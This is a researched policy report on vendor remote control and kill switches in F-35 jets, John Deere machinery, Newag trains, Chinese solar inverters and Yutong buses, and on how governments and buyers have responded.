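Few buyers could replace the files. An American unit, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, programs and tests them for eleven countries, including Britain, Australia, Japan, Denmark and Belgium. These countries pay all its costs, yet American policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jet, and asked again in 2006. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says the Americans finally refused in 2009, on the assumption that partners would trust them to always act in good faith.

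A shortage of spare parts would ground jets one at a time, probably over weeks and months. The owner would use up its stock of parts, then cannibalise some aircraft to repair others. American experience suggests that this would not keep the fleet flying for long, because shortages of spares already ground many US F-35s in peacetime. A buyer can order a bigger stock in advance, but making the parts at home is close to impossible because Lockheed and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney hold the technical data. The makers also seal many of the electronic boxes to comply with export controls, and only designated facilities may repair them, so an owner who can't open them also can't check them for a hidden switch.

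Losing software updates would take the longest to matter, perhaps years. Lockheed is developing a package called Block 4, which includes better electronic warfare equipment and support for more weapons. A jet without it would fly as before but fall behind its opponents. Switzerland is entitled by contract to the same Block 4 standard as other customers. Its ministry also notes that Switzerland decides for itself whether to install upgrades on its American air-to-air missiles, which keep working without them. Being able to decline upgrades protects an owner from a harmful update, but the supplier could still withhold a useful one.

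Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, accepts that this dependence is real but doubts that it is the buyers' main problem. He argues that a country that also gets its targeting, satellite communications and munitions from the United States could hardly fight a long war without American help, whatever aircraft it flies. The Swiss ministry made a narrower version of this argument, saying that European fighters also use American satellite navigation and the Link-16 data link. This is a good reason to doubt that a different jet would solve the problem, but it does not reassure a country that fears a quarrel with Washington, because these are more things Washington could withhold.

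### The Israeli exception

As of March 2025, Israel was the only operator to have negotiated an exemption from much of this dependence. Its version, the F-35I, can operate outside ALIS and ODIN. Israel may install its own software and carry out the heaviest repairs itself, and it has a special test aircraft for such work. It still needs spare parts from abroad, although it seems to have extra sources for them. It is also among the eleven countries that pay for mission data from the American complex.

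An independent F-35 is therefore technically possible, at least in large part, but other buyers would need American permission. No European buyer has obtained comparable terms. Instead, British, Italian and other firms have won work making parts of the jet, which gives their governments something to withhold in return. But the work also ties those firms to the United States. BAE Systems, the largest British arms maker, earned 42% of its revenue there in 2023, compared with 26% in Britain.

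### What happened to the orders

Governments that already had F-35s on order mostly kept them, and some bought more.

| | Orders before March 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | 88 | Under review since March 2025, with 16 jets committed |
| **Switzerland** | 36 | Cut to about 30 in March 2026 |
| **Denmark** | 27 | Announced 16 more in October 2025 |
| **Belgium** | 34 | Decided in July 2025 to buy 11 more |
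| **Britain** | 48, with more planned | Chose 12 of a nuclear-capable version in June 2025 |
| **Netherlands** | 58 | Had added the last six in 2024, before the dispute |
| **Spain** | None | Ruled the jet out in August 2025 |
| **Portugal** | None | Minister voiced doubts in March 2025 |

Denmark increased its F-35 fleet by more than half, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that fear of disabling drives these decisions. Greenland is part of the Danish kingdom, and Trump had refused to rule out taking it by force, so Denmark had more reason than any other buyer to imagine its jets failing in a confrontation with the United States. Belgium's government also went ahead, despite a motion in the Chamber of Representatives complaining that the F-35 makes the country totally dependent on the United States.

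These countries had already trained pilots and built hangars for the jet and accepted the dependence that comes with it, so buying sixteen more adds little to that dependence. Spain and Portugal had no F-35s and could reject the jet with little or no loss, though Spain's navy will have nothing to replace the ageing Harriers on its carrier. If lost trust reduces Lockheed's sales, it will therefore probably do so first among countries that have yet to buy the F-35. Those losses would be hard to see, because nobody publishes a list of orders that were never placed.

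### Price, tariffs and factories

The Swiss government gave "fiscal reasons" for reducing its F-35 purchase, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and the figures support that explanation. Public opposition could make the cut look like an effect of the kill-switch scare, since surveys found that most Swiss people opposed the purchase, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II fighter*.

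Switzerland had agreed to buy 36 jets for about 6 billion francs, a price it believed was fixed. In the summer of 2025 its government, the Federal Council, disclosed that the fixed price no longer applied and the jets could cost between 650 million and 1.3 billion francs more. It blamed American inflation, commodity prices and tariffs. Keeping all 36 jets would have cost an extra 1.1 billion francs. According to La Télé's *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35* (2026), the government instead asked for 394 million francs and a smaller fleet. Parliament approved the request in September 2026 over the objections of the left.

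The Swiss government could easily have used the price dispute as an excuse to withdraw from the purchase. It had another excuse when Washington imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, but the Swiss president confirmed the purchase anyway, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Switzerland to proceed with F-35 and Patriot air defence system purchase*. A government that seriously feared a remote shutdown would have used one of these excuses.

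The price dispute damaged trust in another way. The *Faktenblatt Air2030*, a fact sheet from the Swiss procurement agency armasuisse, had assured the public that the contract terms on cost were binding. A parliamentary committee later concluded that the fixed price had never existed, according to *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026). In its report, the committee also found that armasuisse's lawyers had taken no part in the negotiations. The Joint Program Office had told worried allies to rely on well-established agreements, but Switzerland had relied on one and learned that the Americans read it differently.

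Canada's motives are harder to separate. *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026) reports that Ottawa expected to finish its review of the F-35 purchase in 2025, but the review still had no deadline by October 2026. Stephen Fuhr, the former fighter pilot in charge of defence procurement, has called the F-35 unaffordable. Defence minister David McGuinty listed industrial benefits and new autonomous aircraft among the factors in the decision, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

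McGuinty had also acknowledged in August that the jets were a "point of debate or dialog" in trade talks with the United States (Trinh, 2026, *F-35 review part of ‘extremely complex’ negotiation as trade talks continue*). Canada has not committed to 72 of the 88 jets. The original deal was worth about $14 billion to Lockheed, so at its average price those 72 would bring in more than $11 billion. A buyer has this leverage only until it signs, which may explain why Ottawa is in no hurry.

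The Swedish company Saab is offering to build its Gripen E fighter in Canada. *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (Pugliese, 2026) describes the company's plans to work with several of the country's top aerospace firms. *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026) cites industry sources who said the government was considering a mixed fleet of more than 88 aircraft. Such a fleet would fit a wish for factory jobs and for some fighters that Washington could not ground, though it would make little sense as a way to save money.

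The Gripen would meet the second wish only in part, because its F414 engine comes from the American company GE. Saab's offer includes overhauling the engines at a plant near Toronto, so Canadian mechanics could keep them running longer without outside help, but they would still need American parts. Buyers who want to rely even less on American suppliers tend to look at the Rafale. FMES's *F-35, Rafale* (2025), a French study, describes the Rafale's customers, among them Egypt, India and Qatar, as countries that put strategic independence first. French leaders saw the scare as a chance to sell more Rafales. President Macron said in March 2025 that Europeans who buy the F-35 should be offered the Rafale, and that this would also help France build it faster.

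Canada has continued to prepare for the F-35. It received its first two jets in October 2026, at a base in Arizona, and has ordered spare parts. The same month, McGuinty announced a $4 billion project for the transition to the aircraft, according to Cosh (2026) in *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project*. A stock of parts is one of the few protections against a cut-off that a buyer can buy, though every air force needs spare parts anyway.

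Spain's reason was industrial, since it helps build the Eurofighter and its government wanted to spend most of its new defence money in Europe. Melo's remark in Portugal is the clearest case of a minister citing the fear of losing support, but Portugal had no contract to cancel. None of these governments has publicly cancelled an F-35 order because it feared a kill switch.

Lockheed has plenty of work. On 22 October 2026 it reached a framework agreement with the Pentagon for 850 jets over ten years, subject to approval by Congress (Satam, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*). The agreement is weak evidence about allied trust, because the American armed forces are the largest customer.

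### Would a better denial have helped?

A more convincing denial would have settled the rumour about a switch but not the ministers' complaint. Even if Lockheed had let Belgian engineers inspect every sealed box and line of code, and they had found nothing, Belgium would still get its mission data from an American unit and send its electronics to repair shops that Washington can stop it from using. The denial may have done some harm, because it prompted TWZ and others to explain in detail why nobody would need a switch.

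In October 2026, the American promise of support came to look even weaker. Ukrainian forces reported that Starshield terminals, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet equipment, had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. The blog post *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that the American military, and ultimately the president, decides any such limits. Musk later said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Reports differ on who ordered the restriction, and a satellite terminal needs a constant network connection, which a fighter does not. But an F-35 buyer could now point to American military equipment that had been remotely restricted during a war.

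The ability to operate the jet without outside support for a useful length of time would reassure such a buyer. Israel has more of this ability than any other buyer. A more limited version might consist of a year's spare parts, a national laboratory for mission data and the right to repair the sealed boxes. The United States would lose leverage by granting any of these, and Lockheed would lose repair income, so neither has much reason to offer them to a customer who will buy the jet anyway.

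### Turkey's seven years

The United States has openly used its control over the F-35 once. Turkey was a partner in the programme, with jets on order and companies making parts, when it bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme, with the support of other partners. The Turkish air force never received the jets it had paid for, and Turkish firms were dropped from the supply chain.

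On 1 December 2026 Trump said that the United States would "give" Turkey the F-35 after all, because Turkish leaders had told Washington that they were getting rid of the S-400s, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey* (2026). If both sides follow through, the United States will have got what it asked for after more than seven years. During that time Turkey developed its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. The United States applied pressure by withholding jets, parts and contracts, and a kill switch would have added nothing to that pressure.

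Other customers kept choosing the F-35 after Turkey's expulsion. Switzerland did so in 2021 and Canada in 2022, although Washington had shown that it would keep jets a customer had paid for. They presumably judged that this would never happen to them, since Turkey had bought Russian missiles after repeated warnings and they had no intention of buying any. By 2025 buyers could no longer be sure what would lead Washington to cut them off, or whether it would warn them first. Melo complained that an ally that had "always been predictable" no longer was.

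## Disabled tractors from Ukraine and disabled trains in Poland

Farm machines stolen in Ukraine and passenger trains in Poland stopped working, apparently because of software. The farm machines had an anti-theft lock, which the industry admits exists. The trains allegedly had a hidden lock that sent repair work to the manufacturer. By contrast, nobody has switched off an ally's F-35 or shown that Nvidia's H20 contains a shutdown feature.

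### Twenty-seven machines from Melitopol

Russian forces have occupied Melitopol, a farming city in southern Ukraine, since early March 2022. CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* describes how troops robbed Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, over several weeks. The account comes mainly from one unnamed local contact. The troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took all 27 of the dealership's machines, worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each.

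Some of the machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia. The machines had GPS, so somebody on the Ukrainian side could track them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. According to the contact, the thieves then found that they could not turn the harvesters on because somebody had locked the machines remotely.

CNN did not report who had disabled the equipment. *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022), an article in The Drive, noted this omission, and The Drive asked Deere about it but did not get an answer in time. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) nevertheless credited the dealer, and Entrepreneur credited Deere. The German broadcaster DW found a comment on Agrotek's Facebook posts in which Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the stolen equipment, confirmed the remote locking, but DW's account doesn't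 make clear who sent the command.

How many people can lock a machine depends on whether dealers can do it or only Deere can. If only Deere can, one American company holds the power, along with any government that can give it orders. If dealers can too, the power extends to staff in hundreds of offices, including one that Russian troops had just occupied.

It is also unclear how many machines stopped. Reichenberger (2022) wrote in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that only some did, and CNN's contact spoke specifically about harvesters. The thieves had reportedly found consultants in Russia to try to get around the protection, but nobody seems to have reported whether they succeeded.

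### A theft defeated, or a warning to farmers

Most people who shared the story liked it because the theft had failed. It is also the closest real event to what ASML's reported switch is supposed to do in Taiwan. The stolen machines came from a dealer's stock, so locking them did not ruin any customer's harvest.

The lock was only a partial defence, though. It did not deter the troops, who kept coming back for weeks, and Agrotek did not get its machines back. A harvester that won't start still has an engine, tyres and gearboxes that fit other harvesters, and CNN's contact expected the thieves to earn some money by selling the machines for parts. The thieves had also carelessly left the tracking equipment working all the way to Chechnya.

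The writer Cory Doctorow argued in Pluralistic's *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"* (2022) that anyone able to hack, pressure or persuade Deere could stop any Deere tractor in the world. Russian hackers had already broken into Ukrainian infrastructure, and the same kill switch could let them attack Ukraine's farms.

Deere had publicly acknowledged much of this two years earlier, before the war. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Farmers Fight John Deere Over Who Gets to Fix an $800,000 Tractor*, from March 2020, a Deere spokesman said that many manufacturers can remotely control the vehicles they sell. He said Deere had never activated the capability except in construction equipment in China, where financing terms required it. Being able to stop a machine remotely makes it easier for a lender to collect payments.

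Even a short stoppage at the wrong time of year can cause a farmer large losses. Bill Blauhorn, a Nebraska farmer, told the magazine he waited five hours for a mechanic to reset the software on a combine made by Case IH, a rival of Deere, as a windstorm approached. The delay contributed to the loss of at least 15% of the crop. An attacker who stopped thousands of machines during harvest could do lasting damage even if Deere restored them within days.

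"Any tractor" is an exaggeration, however. Deere reportedly had 35% of Ukraine's tractor market in 2014, but Reichenberger lists many other makes in use there, including Belarusian tractors and a popular local model from Kharkiv. Old tractors with no modem can't receive remote commands. Some farmers also replace Deere's software with unauthorised versions, many of them from Ukraine. Doctorow suspected that the thieves would use Ukrainian software to revive their harvesters.

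Doctorow also claimed that Deere built its kill switches to control American farmers, but the evidence for this is weaker. DW reports that thieves regularly target farm machinery, that insurers recommend GPS tracking, and that many manufacturers have software for disabling stolen vehicles. American farmers' complaints about locks are usually about repairs. A sensor in the exhaust system records a fault, the tractor will not run, and only a dealer has the software to clear the fault. Jeremy Davis, an independent mechanic in Nebraska, said that at least half the repairs he saw involved such faults. He could replace the broken filter but could not restart the machine.

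Deere profits from this service dependence. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, parts and services were three to six times as profitable for Deere and its dealers as selling new equipment. Margins like these give a manufacturer a motive to make independent repair difficult. Critics accuse the Polish train maker Newag of secretly acting on the same motive.

### Trains that would not leave the workshop

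Newag makes the Impuls, an electric passenger train used by several of Poland's regional railways. Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway in Lower Silesia, sent some of its Impuls trains to SPS, an independent workshop, for maintenance, and afterwards they would not start. The rail news site RailTarget reports that SPS tried to tow one of the stranded trains with a working Impuls, but that train also stopped once the two were coupled. Another Impuls broke down in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin, at the other end of the country.

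With more than half the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty for every day of delay. Newag said a "safety system" was blocking the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out what the software was doing.

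The researchers reported that the control software contained conditions under which a train would not start even though nothing was mechanically wrong with it. One condition compared the train's position with stored coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. Another locked a train that had not run for a set number of days. Idle time can indicate a workshop visit, because a train stands still for weeks during a major inspection and seldom does so in service, but the test is crude because it would also lock a train that had only been parked in a siding for weeks.

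Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate*, which summarises an investigation by the Polish website Onet, adds that trains failed to start after travelling a million kilometres, and that several stopped without explanation after 21 November 2022. A social-media report from the first day of the later trial, *Dziś rusza sprawa firmy kolejowej Newag przeciw hakerom z Dragon Sektor*, also mentions dates and places, and says that somebody could trigger some of the stoppages remotely. The claim about remote triggering has the least support. The other reported conditions needed no outside signal, like the hidden timer that Yuyuan Tantian imagined in the H20, but in this case the trains actually stopped.

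### Newag's answer

In *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), a "white book" on the affair, Newag denies that its software has ever contained anything designed to age the product. It accuses SPS of replacing original parts, including wheels and brake discs, with unsuitable substitutes, and says that a court judgment confirmed its complaint about the discs. In an earlier statement, reported in Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*, Newag said that nobody had produced proof that it deliberately installed faulty software, and that it had been warning the authorities since 2022 about unauthorised interference with its trains.

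The complaint about parts may be justified, and wrong brake discs are dangerous. But a manufacturer worried about brakes would normally warn the operator and the railway regulator. A lock triggered by a workshop's coordinates would be a strange safety measure, since it would stop well-repaired trains as well as badly repaired ones.

Newag's own lawsuit weakened its better defence, that outsiders had interfered with the trains. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has accepted that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. If so, its researchers cannot have planted the locks they reported. Somebody else could have, but few people had both the access and a reason to stop trains in workshops that compete with Newag. Janusz Cieszyński, a former minister for digital affairs, also publicly backed the findings. The evidence that the locks existed is strong and points towards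 Newag, although no court is known to have decided who wrote them.

### Suing the people who looked

Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw in 2024, alleging defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, July 2024). The case opened on 28 August, with Newag demanding almost 6 million złoty, or about €1.4 million. That sum is minor for a train maker, at less than a seventh of the price of one new train in a recent Polish tender, but it could ruin the three defendants who are individual researchers.

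In February 2024, the office of Poland's national prosecutor told the speaker of parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether somebody had misled the operators of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024). The competition authority also took up the matter. As of December 2026, three years after the story broke, none of these proceedings appears to have produced a public result.

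Owners who distrust foreign chips might want to hire experts to read the code and publish what they find. Dragon Sector did this work on the Polish trains, and its researchers then spent years as defendants. Others may decide that a similar inspection is not worth the risk unless the buyer's contract gives them the right to carry it out. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* argues that such suits also hurt the vendor, because public anger over them makes right-to-repair laws more likely.

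### What a hidden lock is worth

Deere's remote lock can influence people who know about it. Thieves may leave a tractor alone, and a borrower may pay on time, because somebody could lock the machine. A secret lock, like the one alleged in Newag's trains, cannot influence anyone in that way. It can only bring in repair work, and only until a customer becomes suspicious enough to have the software examined.

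Buyers can also avoid software that they know about and dislike. Andrew McHargue of Nebraska, tired of fault codes on a machine that had cost $300,000 in 2014, spent another $160,000 on a 2010 model without the latest software. Operators of Impuls trains could not make that choice, because the documentation did not mention the software that could disable them.

Even so, Newag has kept winning orders. Railway Gazette's *Newag news* reports that in December 2025 the freight operator Orlen Kolej ordered 40 locomotives from Newag and its Polish rival Pesa, in contracts worth over 800 million złoty. In January 2026 the Małopolska region and its railway ordered seven more Newag passenger trains. When the scandal broke, a senior regional official had called the 26 Newag trains it already had safe.

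Lack of competition probably explains much of this. When the national operator Polregio invited bids for 22 trains in 2026, only Pesa and Newag responded, according to RailMarket's *POLREGIO selects PESA as supplier for its 22 new EMUs* (2026). Polregio chose Pesa, and there is no sign that the locks affected its choice. An operator that refused to deal with Newag could have been left with a single bidder, which could have charged what it liked. Deere's customers were loyal too. A 2017 survey by Farm Equipment found that 84% of Deere owners planned to buy another Deere, though that was well before the Melitopol case.

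### Repair rules and contract terms

American farmers have won more through the courts than by buying from other manufacturers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, joined several states in suing Deere for restricting the full version of its repair software to authorised dealers. Deere called the suit baseless and, in *Deere & Company Responds to Complaint from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), pointed to its "long-standing commitment to customer self-repair".

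The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, sets out the terms, which went to a judge for approval:

- Deere must make diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent workshops.
- Dealers may not retaliate against people who repair their own machines or take them elsewhere.
- Deere pays five states $1 million for their costs and accepts ten years of supervision.

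A separate class action had already produced a $99 million settlement in April, with similar promises about tools. *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that it covers more than 200,000 farmers and includes no finding of wrongdoing. The settlement averages less than $500 per farmer before lawyers' fees. *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (DTN, 2026) quotes an expert's estimate that Deere's practices had led to overcharges of $190 million to $387 million, so the fund would return about a quarter to a half of the money. The court gave preliminary approval in May and scheduled a fairness hearing for 29 October (Farm Policy News, 2026).

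These settlements address the common problem of a machine that breaks down and can't run again until a dealer comes. They do much less about deliberate remote shutdown. Raza's account of the FTC terms does not mention remote locking, and Deere has a legitimate reason to keep that function out of the toolkit, since a thief could buy the same tools as a farmer. Farmers who want both independent repair and protection against theft will have to trust somebody to control the remote lock.

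After Massachusetts passed a repair law for cars in 2012, manufacturers made their repair tools available across the United States, and campaigners hoped that a law in one state could do the same for tractors. Polish railways have less legal protection, because the European Union's 2024 right-to-repair directive covers consumer goods such as washing machines and phones. A railway therefore has to protect itself through its purchase contracts.

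Such a contract could require the manufacturer to list every condition under which the software will stop a train, and to give independent workshops whatever they need to restart it. It could also give the operator's own experts the right to read the code without being sued. The most useful term might be a daily penalty on the manufacturer for any stoppage caused by an unlisted condition. In Lower Silesia, SPS faced the penalties even though it had not written the software.

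## Chinese solar inverters and buses in Europe

In the H20 dispute, China feared that Nvidia could remotely disable chips it sold to Chinese customers. European and American governments have the same fear about solar equipment and electric buses from Chinese vendors, and they have better evidence for it than China has published about Nvidia. In November 2024 a Chinese company's solar equipment stopped working in American homes. In 2025 a Norwegian transport operator found that a Chinese manufacturer had remote access to the power system of one of the operator's buses. Neither case involved sabotage, but governments have since limited vendors' remote access, withheld public money and, in the United States, blocked new models.

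### What an inverter does

Solar panels produce direct current, which flows one way, while the grid carries alternating current, which reverses many times a second. An inverter converts the panels' current for the grid. None of the world's solar panels, which supply nearly 9% of its electricity, could function without one, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). The inverter also controls how much power flows and coordinates the panels with batteries and car chargers. Most modern inverters connect to the internet, partly so that the manufacturer can update and repair them remotely.

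A household whose inverter stops can normally draw power from the grid instead, but many inverters stopping at once can endanger everyone else's supply. A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. When a lot of generation disappears, the remaining turbines slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles a second. Reserve plants and batteries have only seconds to fill the gap. If they fail, more equipment disconnects to protect itself, and the shortage grows. An attacker could also change the inverters' settings to push the voltage too high or too low.

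Estimates of how much power an attacker would need to control start at about 3 gigawatts (GW), a figure pv magazine takes from a report by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's main lobby group. Grid operators in continental Europe plan their fastest reserves to cover a sudden loss of that size. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade group, told DW that about 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption.

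The effect of a sudden power loss also depends on where and how it happens. *The Dragon in the Grid* (Hobhouse, 2026), a brief for the European Union's security institute, cites members of the European Parliament who said that a sudden loss of 2.1 GW set off Spain's blackout of April 2025. According to *Power Surge* (USCC, 2025), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, the blackout stopped transport, payments and water supplies in Spain and Portugal for 18 hours, though no cyberattack caused it.

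In PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*, Podewils says over 200 GW of European solar capacity is linked to Chinese-made inverters, or about 60% of the 338 GW in place at the end of 2024. Huawei alone accounts for 115 GW, according to the parliamentarians.

Podewils's members compete with the Chinese vendors, and the figure overstates what those vendors could switch off. It counts capacity, so it includes inverters that have never been online and others behind a utility's firewall. The Council compares the total to 200 nuclear power plants, but solar panels produce nothing at night and little on a dark winter day, so an attacker would have to strike when it is sunny. Still, if vendors could reach even a twentieth of those inverters on a sunny day, they would control up to 10 GW.

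Rooftop solar panels have the weakest protection. Few of their owners will have installed a firewall, and Hobhouse reports that SolarPower Europe considers the EU's main cybersecurity directive sufficient for utilities but says it does not apply to small generators. Rooftop panels make up 15–16% of generating capacity in the Netherlands. If a typical house has 10 kW of panels, 300,000 houses would total 3 GW.

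### Radios missing from the manual

A Reuters report of 14 May 2025, reproduced in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025), turned this into a political issue. Two unnamed people told Reuters that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found that some Chinese inverters contained communication devices the product documents did not list. One of them said that over nine months the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

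Utilities usually rely on firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China. A radio with its own connection to the mobile network could bypass these firewalls. One of the sources called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid".

The two people named no manufacturer or model and did not say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined, so the share of inverters containing the radios is unknown. Nobody described a radio receiving a command. The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discovery, and said that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers need to know about them. A manufacturer might, for innocent reasons, put the same circuit board in several products and leave the radio out of the manual for customers who had not paid for mobile monitoring.

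The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*), which seems fair. A radio on a circuit board is much easier to find than a hidden circuit inside a chip like the H20, and anyone who knew the inverter model could buy one and open it. But the sources declined to name any models, so other experts could not confirm the claim and manufacturers could not rebut it.

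China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". It did not say whether the radios existed, which would have been hard to do because nobody had identified the products. Huawei declined to comment.

Later accounts dropped most of the uncertainty. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that an investigation had "revealed" what the report claimed. Hobhouse wrote that the components were "designed to allow backdoor communication", a stronger claim about intent than the Department of Energy was willing to make. The American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret, but the public evidence is still two anonymous people's description of equipment that nobody else has seen.

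### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

The same article mentioned a better-documented event from November 2024, when inverters made by the Chinese company Ningbo Deye Technology stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Their screens showed a message that the devices were not allowed in Pakistan, the United States or Britain, and contact information for owners. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German technology blog, dates the shutdown to 15 November.

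The shutdown, the best-known case of a Chinese vendor disabling equipment in American homes, apparently arose from a dispute over sales rights. Deye makes inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other firms had been importing cheaper units under Deye's own brand, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce its contract. USCC concluded that the shutdown was meant to enforce Sol-Ark's exclusive deal and was not sabotage.

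Deye gave another reason, telling the German news site heise online that the inverters lacked a safety certification required in the United States and could be dangerous. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that only "a few inverters" had shown a message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. It said the devices regularly check whether they are authorised and show the message automatically if the check fails. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households replacement inverters. BornCity reports that Sol-Ark sold these at a reduced price until the end of the year.

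Deye's explanation implies that its inverters in effect came with a usage licence that customers had not heard of. It also fits poorly with the timing. If the check only compared an inverter's location with a fixed rule, an unauthorised unit should have failed soon after installation. Instead, working inverters stopped at about the same time, so something had probably changed, either in a list on Deye's servers or in the inverters' firmware. USCC leaves open whether Deye sent a command or the built-in check disabled the inverters, but this makes little difference to owners, because Deye wrote the check and decides who passes it.

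Deye's count is also doubtful. BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama, and a reader in Costa Rica wrote that they lost power and water for 16 days before Deye supplied an unlocking code. The reader had the European version of the inverter and found different firmware on it afterwards. If this anonymous blog comment is accurate, the lock affected people who had nothing to do with the American dispute. Reuters could not determine the total, and nobody appears to have published one. The incident did not cause a blackout.

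According to BornCity, offline inverters kept working. But owners may find it difficult to protect themselves by blocking the vendor. Deye had sold small inverters for balcony solar panels in Germany without a relay that the safety standard requires, and it later supplied the part for free. Some owners did not install it and blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that new firmware then apparently arrived from other addresses, and the inverters without the relay stopped feeding in power. Deye had a good safety reason for the update, but the update overrode the choice of owners who had deliberately refused it.

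### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two of its electric buses for remote access in August 2025. It drove them into a mine at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News says Ruter called the test "Lion Cage". One bus was new and came from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was three years old and came from the Dutch company VDL.

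Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong can reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. This access includes the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air.

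Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus remotely, or that Yutong had ever tried. An Associated Press story printed in Newsday was less careful, and began by reporting that the test showed the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off".

The comparison with VDL is also limited, because the test used one bus of each make and the two were three years apart in age. The difference it found may be between new and old buses as much as between Chinese and Dutch ones. Manufacturers have been adding remote updates to vehicles of all kinds, and a new VDL bus might have them too.

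Yutong answered that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the driving controls, and that it stores European data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt. Where the data is stored does not affect who can send a bus a command. The rest of the answer conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply, unless Yutong meant that it does not use that access. Ruter had physical access to the bus and less reason to distort the result, since it had bought Yutong's buses and would have to explain any problem to its passengers.

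In response to the Norwegian results, the Danish transport agency Movia, which also has Yutong buses, and Denmark's civil protection authorities examined the same risk. Britain's transport department raised it with the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ruter kept its buses. Their systems are only loosely connected to one another and have a single link to the outside, so Ruter could isolate them fairly easily. It began building a barrier that holds incoming signals until staff have reviewed them. Staff can then refuse harmful updates and still accept useful ones, provided they recognise which are harmful. Ruter also promised stricter requirements for future purchases and warned that buses would become harder to isolate as manufacturers added driver assistance and automation. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz, so the barrier could be useful beyond Oslo.

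### From limits on access to bans

Lithuania wrote a similar remedy for the power grid into law. On 12 November 2024, three days before the Deye inverters stopped, its parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of large solar and wind farms and batteries (LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024)). The law covers installations above 100 kilowatts. According to the European Solar Manufacturing Council, its main rule is that companies from countries listed as threats in Lithuania's security strategy must not be able to change the output of these installations or turn them on or off.

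Lithuanians can still buy and install Chinese inverters. According to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*, the law applies only to remote access by manufacturers without a third party involved. New installations had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones a year later. At the time of the vote, the energy ministry counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold, some with Chinese control systems. Rooftop installations below the threshold are exempt, although the energy minister has said the government could extend the rules to them.

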